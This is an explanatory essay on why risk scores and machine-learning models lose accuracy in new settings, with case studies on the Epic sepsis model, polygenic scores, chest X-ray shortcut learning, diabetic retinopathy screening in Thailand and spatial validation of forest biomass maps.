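A risk score uses facts from a person's records, such as age, pulse and recent test results, to estimate how likely some event is. Many scores are logistic regressions, which multiply each fact by a fixed weight, add up the products and convert the sum into a probability. Developers choose the weights that best fit past cases with known outcomes.

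Those weights depend on who the past cases were. Sepsis, the organ damage that an infection can set off, is easier to tell from a sprained ankle than from advanced cancer, so a score that works in an emergency department may do badly on a cancer ward. The weights also depend on how staff keep records. If one hospital orders a lactate blood test for everyone with a fever, and another orders it only when a doctor suspects sepsis, the entry "lactate ordered" looks the same in both hospitals' records but is much stronger evidence of sepsis at the second. Finally, the weights depend on what the developers counted as a case, and the definition of sepsis is disputed.

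### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals. Its sepsis model, a logistic regression, scores each inpatient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. According to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* in Fierce Healthcare, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model by 2021. In its own documents, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

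That year a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent validation. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the university's health system, which had contributed no data to the model. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations.

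An alert is most useful for a patient whom doctors would otherwise treat late. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset. They made up 7% of all the septic patients, not 7% of those whom clinicians missed, as some news reports say. Healthcare Innovation adds that 60% of the 1,709 unflagged patients still got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged a smaller share of the patients treated late (about 21%) than of those treated on time (39%).

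According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one who developed sepsis during the stay. If they had re-examined patients at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case. Staff could notice the false alarms, but the missed cases were much harder to see, because a septic patient with a score of 3 looked like any other low-risk patient and most of the missed patients got antibiotics anyway.

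### A dispute over what counts as sepsis

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. He told University of Michigan IHPI that the gap came from two of Epic's choices. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. It also dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and discarded scores from after onset. This is an outcome-definition mismatch, in which the developer and the hospital use different rules to decide who had the same named event.

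Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives the longest account of Epic's reply. The company said the threshold was low and better suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also said the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

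A low threshold can explain false alarms but not the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Raising the threshold would also have made the model miss even more than 67% of cases. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the hospital's operations committee had chosen the threshold from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, although Epic called it hypothetical. The 183 patients are a fair point in the model's favour, but they amount to one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

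The choice of sepsis definition matters more. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared Michigan's AUROC of 0.63 with the 0.83 that another team got for the original model when sepsis was defined by diagnosis codes. The patients may have differed too, so that comparison is weak evidence on its own. They also ran version 2 of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, and checked the same predictions against three official definitions, so the patients were the same in each comparison.

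The number of septic encounters ranged from 2,366 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules to 5,832 under Sepsis-3, which is common in research and was used to train the model. For the same model and patients, AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 and was highest under the Medicare-based definition. Positive predictive value, at the best-balanced threshold for each definition, ranged from 5.9% to 11.4% and was highest under Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more than twice as many encounters as septic.

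### Predictions made before treatment began

Epic's choice of onset time creates another problem because the original model's inputs included antibiotic orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score can rise. If the patient later meets the formal criteria, the model gets credit for predicting sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

Kamran and colleagues tested this on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They looked for the first order that suggested clinicians suspected sepsis, whether for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the septic hospitalizations, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then scored the model three times, with progressively earlier cut-offs.

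| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first suspicious order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalizations, so an early alert was no more informative than picking a patient at random. The top row also shows how a developer and a hospital could both report honest figures that differ widely.

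It is less clear how much of the fall comes from losing the orders that reflect doctors' suspicions, because early in a stay there is less data of every kind. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a fall of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so perhaps 0.06 is due to the orders. Part of the fall may also be an artefact of the method, because each patient was assigned their highest score before the cut-off, and an earlier cut-off gives a septic patient less time to reach a high score.

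Alerts also came late in two county emergency departments in Houston, where the original model also used a threshold of 6. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters there. Half of the alerts on septic patients came after sepsis began, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. Within a six-hour window, sensitivity was 14.7%. Staff saw alerts in only 5% of encounters, compared with 18% at Michigan, although a Houston alert appeared only if somebody opened the patient's chart.

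### The same test at 7% and 2% prevalence

As in the tomato classifier's epidemic, positive predictive value (PPV) depends on prevalence even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If $p$ is the share of patients who develop sepsis, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

Fierce Healthcare reports a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% at Michigan. Among 1,000 patients at 7% prevalence, 70 have sepsis and the model flags 23 of them. It also flags 158 of the 930 others, so 23 of 181 alerts (13%) are correct. (The study's figure is 12%, because its exact prevalence was 6.6%.) With the same sensitivity and specificity in a hospital with 2% prevalence, the model would flag about 7 of 20 septic patients and 167 of 980 others. About 4% of alerts would be correct, and staff would have to examine 26 flagged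 patients to find each case, instead of eight.

The share of unflagged patients who really are free of sepsis rises from 94% to 98%, but only because fewer patients have it.

This calculation assumes pure label shift, but hospitals with less sepsis usually have different patients too. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals and split the results by age. Positive predictive value was 13.7% among patients over 69, whose sepsis prevalence was 7.0%, but 22.9% among those under 34, whose prevalence was 0.7%. The formula would have predicted about 1.4% for the younger group if its sensitivity and specificity had matched the older group's. Specificity was 99.2% in the younger group and 67.8% in the older one, presumably because few young patients have the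 abnormal readings that set off a false alarm.

The original model shows a similar pattern between hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. The formula is therefore useful for seeing the effect of a change in prevalence by itself, but it doesn't replace measuring sensitivity and specificity in the new hospital.

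### Version 2 and the position in 2026

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the regression with boosted decision trees (a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), adopted Sepsis-3 as the outcome and let each hospital retrain the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model. To compare the systems, the researchers found the threshold that would catch 60% of the septic patients at each one.

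| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold | AUROC | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

Version 2 is clearly better than the original model, whose AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Dutta and colleagues also found that AUROC fell little when they counted only predictions made before antibiotics or blood cultures, but under Sepsis-3 it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order.

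Comparing these results with the 0.63 from 2021 would be a misleading measure of progress, because the newer studies include people who visited the emergency department and went home, many of whom are easy to recognise as low-risk. At Mass General Brigham, these patients made up 68% of encounters, and AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

A hospital can't borrow another's alert threshold. In the table, a threshold of 14 at Michigan catches the same share of septic patients as a threshold of 37 at Emory, even after local retraining. Hospitals also differ in how fast they get a complete blood count, and Epic considers the first hour's scores unreliable without one. For this reason, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% of septic encounters at Emory and 30% at Michigan, so the real share of septic patients caught in time is lower than 60%.

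Tuttle and colleagues, by contrast, tested the model as shipped, without retraining. They got an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alert overload, lowered AUROC to 0.53. Under this rule, an early false alert can block a later correct one.

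All of these studies use a computerised version of Sepsis-3 that counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is therefore counted as not having it, and if the model flags that patient, the alert counts as a false alarm.

Evidence that the alerts save lives is also weak. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of the original model that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, but the study used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis. If alerts lead doctors to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among patients billed for sepsis falls even if no more patients survive.

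According to Wong and colleagues, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. A hospital choosing any sepsis model faces wide uncertainty about how well it will perform. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, but estimated that the AUROC in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.660 to 0.983.

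### *Ewert v. Canada*

Hospitals can eventually find out who had sepsis, but a prison that keeps someone locked up because of a high risk score doesn't learn whether that person would have reoffended if released, so scores that were wrongly high stay hidden.

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert argued that nobody had shown that they were valid for Indigenous prisoners, although the results could affect a prisoner's security level and chance of parole. The trial judge accepted expert evidence that the tools were open to cultural bias. An appeal court reversed the ruling because Ewert had not proved that they gave false results for Indigenous prisoners.

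In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. The service had known for years of concerns about the tools, but had kept using them without researching whether they were valid for Indigenous prisoners. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

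The court changed who had to produce evidence about whether the tools were accurate for Indigenous people. It did not find that they were inaccurate, though the case is sometimes retold as if it had. The appeal court's approach would have required a prisoner to demonstrate a failure that only the prison service had the records to study.

### Polygenic scores and genetic distance

A polygenic score estimates a trait or disease risk from a person's DNA. It is a weighted sum, $S=\sum_j \hat\beta_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and $\hat\beta_j$ is a weight estimated in a large genetic study. Most participants in those studies have been of European ancestry.

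Many of the variants in the sum are markers that don't affect the trait themselves but that people tend to inherit together with a nearby variant that does. How strongly a marker correlates with the causal variant depends on a population's history. If the correlation is 0.9 in the training population, the marker captures 0.9², or 81%, of the variation that the causal variant explains. If the correlation is 0.5 in another population, the marker captures 25%, even when the causal variant is just as common there and has the same effect. In terms of the measured DNA, this is concept shift, because the same marker goes with a different expected outcome even though the biology is the same. Differences in how common the variants are can lower accuracy further.

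*Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* (Martin, Kanai and colleagues, 2019) compared how accurately scores derived from European data predicted 17 traits in different populations. Average accuracy in people with East Asian ancestry was about half that in Europeans, and in people with African ancestry it was less than a quarter.

The accuracy of polygenic scores declines gradually with genetic distance from the training group, even among people with ancestry from the same continent. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, trained scores on white British people and applied them to patients in Los Angeles. Averaged over 84 traits, estimated accuracy had a correlation of -0.95 with genetic distance. Among patients with European ancestry, it was 14% lower in the most distant tenth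 than in the closest tenth.

That near-perfect correlation describes averages. *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions with people's measured traits and found that genetic distance poorly predicted the error for any one person. Socioeconomic measures explained about as much of the variation in accuracy as genetic distance did. The relationship between accuracy and genetic distance also varied by trait. For several traits related to immunity, accuracy fell almost to zero at only moderate distances.

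## Averages that hide failing groups in medical imaging

External validation can miss a failure if it produces only one score for all patients. A model's accuracy at a new hospital is the average of its accuracy in each patient group, weighted by group size, so a gain in a large group can outweigh a large drop in a small one.

Suppose two models look for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, which then shows up on later X-rays. Model A relies mostly on the lung, while model B has learned to look for the drain. B was more accurate on held-out X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data. Another hospital now tests both on 1,000 of its own patients, with these invented results:

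| Patients at the new hospital | Number | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 800 | 680 (85%) | 768 (96%) |
| Collapsed lung, drain in place | 150 | 120 (80%) | 144 (96%) |
| Collapsed lung, no drain yet | 50 | 35 (70%) | 10 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 835 (83.5%) | 922 (92.2%) |

B has much higher accuracy and specificity than A, and almost the same sensitivity (it detects 154 of 200 cases, against A's 155). But B misses 40 of the 50 untreated patients, the ones a warning could help most. These 50 make up only 5% of all patients, so missing every one of them would lower accuracy by just five points. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warn of this risk in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, because drains often appear on the X-rays labelled as collapsed lung in one large public collection.

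### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues studied pneumonia detection using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks on the NIH data, the Mount Sinai data or both, and used the Indiana data only for testing. The table gives the AUROC of each network.

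| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did worse at the other hospital than at its own. Oddly, a network that scored 0.931 on both hospitals' patients combined scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's patients were tested separately.

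This happens because AUROC compares sick patients with healthy ones, often from different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so about 73% of the pairs in the combined test match a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient. A program that scores X-rays only by hospital gets all of those pairs right and gets half credit for pairs from the same hospital, which brings its AUROC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a program and measured 0.861.

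A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right on 99.95% of X-rays from NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

To test whether the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and they varied only how those cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, AUROC was 0.739 on the two hospitals together and 0.732 in Indiana, which wasn't in the training data. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals together but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

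The rise to 0.899 is firmer evidence than the fall to 0.641, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the uncertainty ranges there overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana. The shortcut clearly inflated the network's score at the hospitals it was trained on, but it is less clear how much it hurt performance elsewhere.

The problem remains even when all the data come from one hospital. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

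Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested the effect of adding a second hospital's X-rays to the training data. They used four public X-ray collections and nine diagnostic labels. For each test, they split patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each of two hospitals, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the groups. Adding the second hospital's data reduced this worst-group accuracy in 43% of comparisons, even though two of the four groups came from that hospital.

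In 37 of these 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients who could be classified correctly from their hospital alone and fell for the rest, as expected if the network had learned the shortcut. Making the disease equally common in both sets of training data helped in some cases but not others.

### Accuracy on the line

If shortcuts often raise accuracy at home (on data like the training data) and lower it elsewhere, the best model at home would be a poor choice for a new hospital. Research on other kinds of images suggested that it is usually a good one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each at home and on data from a different source. Plotted against each other, the two accuracies often fell close to a straight line:

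$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{new}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{home}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. It stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set.

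The line is little help in predicting how far accuracy will fall, since every model can lose ten points and keep its rank. But it suggests that a developer who can't test in the new setting should pick the model that performs best in the original one.

Miller and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on familiar data usually predicts its accuracy on new data, but medical imaging provided an exception. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, which models sort into those with and without tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital that stained and scanned its slides differently ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Stronger augmentation of the training images narrowed this range but did not eliminate it.

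Models that are more accurate in their training domain can even be less accurate outside it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this.

### OODSelect and the images on which better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for downward slopes inside data where the overall slope is upward. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which examples from the new source each model got right. Their search method, OODSelect, then picks a subset of a chosen size $S$ on which home accuracy is the worst possible guide. It gives each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

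$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{home},\ \text{acc}_{new}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation, across models, between home accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples. The second term penalises subsets of the wrong size, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of -0.3 or lower, which Salaudeen and colleagues treat as a reversal. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. The last column gives the correlation on an equally large set of examples that most models got wrong.

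| New data | Size of reversed subset | Correlation, all new data | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | -0.46 | -0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | -0.96 | -0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | -0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
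| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | -0.54 | -0.28 | 0.92 |
| Objects, new photo collection | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | -0.33 | -0.43 | -0.23 |
| Wildlife, new camera | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | -0.40 | -0.54 | -0.22 |
| Objects, sketches | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | -0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The X-ray models had to tell whether an image showed any abnormal finding. Their reversal is stronger in smaller subsets, with a correlation of -0.99 for 30,000 images. (For the 55,000, the paper gives -0.60 in one place and -0.46 in another.)

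Salaudeen and colleagues checked whether OODSelect was just picking difficult images by comparing its selection with the hardest ones. An X-ray that nearly every model gets wrong doesn't help distinguish good models from bad ones, so the correlation across such images should be near zero. A negative correlation requires images that weaker models tend to get right and stronger models tend to get wrong. The correlation was -0.37 for the 10,000 hardest chest X-rays and -0.99 for the 10,000 that OODSelect chose. In this dataset, difficulty explains some of the effect but not most of it.

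### Does choosing the images afterwards exaggerate the effect?

In any large collection, better models will do worse on some images by luck, and a search will find those images. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this mainly by holding out models. They ran the search on 60% of the models, used another 20% to choose settings and computed the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. In a stricter test, they kept whole families of networks apart, for example by searching with one design and testing with another. The correlations changed in strength, but the chest X-ray reversal remained. Random subsets mostly kept the positive correlation of the full data.

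They also report that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. That is true for most rows in the table, but the rank correlations for hospital 5 and the sketches are positive, so a few unusual models may be causing those two reversals.

A larger problem is that the controls hold out models but not images. Every model in a dataset is trained on the same data and scored against the same test labels. Suppose a healthy patient's X-ray is mislabeled "abnormal". A good model will call it normal and lose a point, while a poor one is more likely to gain a point by accident, and the same is true of the held-out models. Wrong labels can therefore produce the same reversal as a shortcut. They are unlikely to account for all of a subset as large as the X-ray one, but a test on new images of the same kind of patient would be more convincing.

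The size of a reversed subset also overstates the number of patients for whom the stronger model does worse. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one on 20 of 100 X-rays, loses on 10 and ties on 70. If a search drops 11 of the wins, the strong model trails 10 to 9 on the remaining 89 images. The reversed subset then contains 89% of the images, although the strong model does worse on only 10 of them.

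*Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations support a weaker claim, that within subsets of that size, models with higher home accuracy tended to have lower average accuracy. They don't show how much lower, or that the top model came last.

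The subsets also may not be groups that a doctor would recognise. Salaudeen and colleagues found that pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, were more common in the X-ray subset than in the full data, at 68% against 61%. The mix of sexes and races differed too. But a seven-point difference doesn't define a group that a hospital could set aside for special care. They also asked AI models to describe what the selected photographs had in common, and got inconsistent answers. They word their main claim more cautiously in the conference abstract, where the upward line "can be" a product of averaging, than in the preprint, where it "often" is.

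The findings still give a hospital good reason to break down its test results by group, but it has to know which groups to look at. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested methods that can use automatically discovered groups. On one dataset, of follicle images, choosing a model by its accuracy in these groups worked about as well as choosing at random, though it was still useful when the group labels were correct.

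### Adult software on children's scans

Age is one grouping that every hospital records. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, a 2026 review, lists four large public X-ray collections in which children make up at most about 3% of the images, and under 1% in two. A model tested on either of those two could fail on every child's image and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

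*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, also from 2026, reviews studies that measured the loss in performance. In one, Hardie (2023) tested two programs that search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. Both programs were trained on scans of adults.

| Program | Nodules found in adults | Nodules found in children |
|---|---|---|
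| MONAI | 95.5% | 53.1% |
| FlyerScan | 83.9% | 68.4% |

A hospital that chose by the adult results would have picked the worse program for children. Two programs can't establish a trend, but OODSelect searches for this kind of reversal, and here it appeared in an existing group rather than one constructed afterwards. The likely cause is nodule size, as the children's nodules averaged 5.4 mm across and the adults' 11.0 mm. In a separate test, a commercial product for adults detected only 39% of children's nodules on thin-slice scans and 26% on thicker ones, and it did much better when small nodules were excluded.

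Some adult models may work well for children. The same review describes a thyroid model whose results suggest that it could. Hospitals have few alternatives to adult models in any case. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) reports that US regulators had cleared no computer-aided detection product specifically for children.

### Rejected eye photographs in Thai clinics

The failures described so far produced answers that looked ordinary. A system that Google tested in Thailand could instead decline to answer, which made its problems visible but shifted the burden to patients and nurses.

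Google's model looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures elsewhere for review, which could take ten weeks. MIT Technology Review reports in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the model was more than 90% accurate and was expected to give a result within ten minutes. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any picture below a quality threshold.

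Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Nurses worked fast and often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images as ungradable. It referred those patients to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and resented referrals they thought were unnecessary. Connections were also slow, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

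The team could respond to the rejections because everyone could see them. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes a change to the study's rules that had eye specialists review rejected images and the patient's records before deciding on a referral. If the model had guessed at the dark images instead of rejecting them, the clinics would have had shorter queues and no obvious reason to change anything.

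The nurses may have been right that many rejected patients in these clinics were healthy, but it would be risky to assume the same elsewhere. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) cites a 50% rate of significant eye disease among patients with ungradable images. The human readers in that study also disagreed about image quality, with rejection rates ranging from 3% to 27%.

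Google's system did well in a larger trial of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). It caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the images, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. The sites referred 31.5% of all patients for eye disease, poor vision or ungradable images.

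Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) reports that Singapore uses AI screening nationwide. In Scotland, an analysis of 11 years of screening found that a model could reduce the share of episodes needing human grading to about 44% while detecting 96.6% of observable disease. For England, the article describes a design in which people check every positive result and a random 10% of negative ones, so that at least some missed cases would be found.

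Ungradable images can also disappear from the averages. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a pooled sensitivity of 95.3% for retinopathy models in real-world use. It also cites a review of poorer countries in which about 31 studies had left ungradable images out of their results. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have ungradable images, and 100 of those 200 have eye disease, along with 80 of the other 800. A model with 95% sensitivity on the gradable images finds 76 of the 80 cases there. If none of the patients with ungradable images sees a specialist, the programme has found 76 of all 180 cases, or 42%, but can still report a sensitivity of 95%.

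## Maps and wildlife models used in new regions

A map made by a model seldom has blank areas, because the model gives every square of land a value, however far that square is from any measurement. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, cite a global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) that covers central Africa and north-eastern Asia, although its makers had no training data from either region. Someone who sees only the map can't tell which values have measurements nearby.

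### Near-copies in the test set

Nearby places tend to be alike, a pattern statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Two forest plots a kilometre apart often have the same soil, climate and logging history, so a measurement at one is a good estimate for the other. This undermines random held-out tests, because a randomly chosen test plot usually has a nearly identical training plot close by.

Suppose a forester measures 100 plots in a square grid, and two wide firebreaks divide them into four stands of 25. Two stands at opposite corners are old and hold about 300 tonnes of wood per hectare, and the two young stands hold about 100. Plots typically differ from their stand's average by 10 tonnes. A model that contains no information about trees gives each plot the value of the nearest measured plot. If the forester holds out a random fifth of the plots, each test plot has a measured neighbour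 in its own stand, so the typical error is 14 tonnes and R² is 0.98. If the forester holds out a whole stand, the nearest measured plot is always across a firebreak, in a stand of the other age. The typical error is then 200 tonnes and R² is about -3, far worse than guessing the average.

In ordinary cross-validation, a developer divides the data at random into parts called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each fold. Spatial cross-validation uses whole areas as the folds.

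### Forest biomass in central Africa

*Uncertainty in the spatial distribution of tropical forest biomass* (Mitchard, Saatchi and colleagues, 2013) compares two biomass maps that national and local projects against deforestation were already using widely. The models behind both maps had good test scores, but the maps show opposite regional patterns in central Africa.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues suspected that the tests were flawed. They repeated the usual method with ground data on 11.8 million trees in five central African countries, which they combined into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. A random forest predicted each square's biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 environmental ones, such as climate and terrain.

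| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 separate areas as folds | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No predictors, always the training average | about 0 | 82 |

They also tested single squares after deleting all the training squares within a chosen radius. R² was 0.50 with no deletions, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 kilometres, and practically zero with a radius above 100 kilometres.

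A second random forest, which received only each square's coordinates, did about as well at every distance. The satellite and environmental variables were also enough to locate a square to within about 25 kilometres. The original model therefore probably used its 36 variables mostly to identify a square's location, and returned something close to the biomass of the nearest training squares. Modellers often look for a spatial pattern in a model's errors, but that check would not have revealed the problem here, since the errors from the random test had no such pattern.

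The score of 0.53 is fair for a square among measured ones, but it doesn't apply to the large unsampled tracts between the clusters of plots, which is where people need a map.

Spatial folds, which hold out whole regions for testing, can overestimate a model's error. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, note that such folds may be unsuitable when plots are spread evenly or randomly across an area. Most of the map is then close to a plot, so predicting a whole held-out region is harder than making the predictions the map requires. Meyer and colleagues recommend choosing folds so that the distances from test plots to their nearest training plots match the distances from the map's squares to their nearest plot.

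In their demonstration, which maps the number of plant species in South America, R² was 0.71 with random folds and 0.47 with matched ones. The choice of folds also affects which model a developer selects. Dropping six of the 11 predictors raised R² to 0.52 with matched folds but left it at 0.71 with random ones.

### Camera traps at new sites

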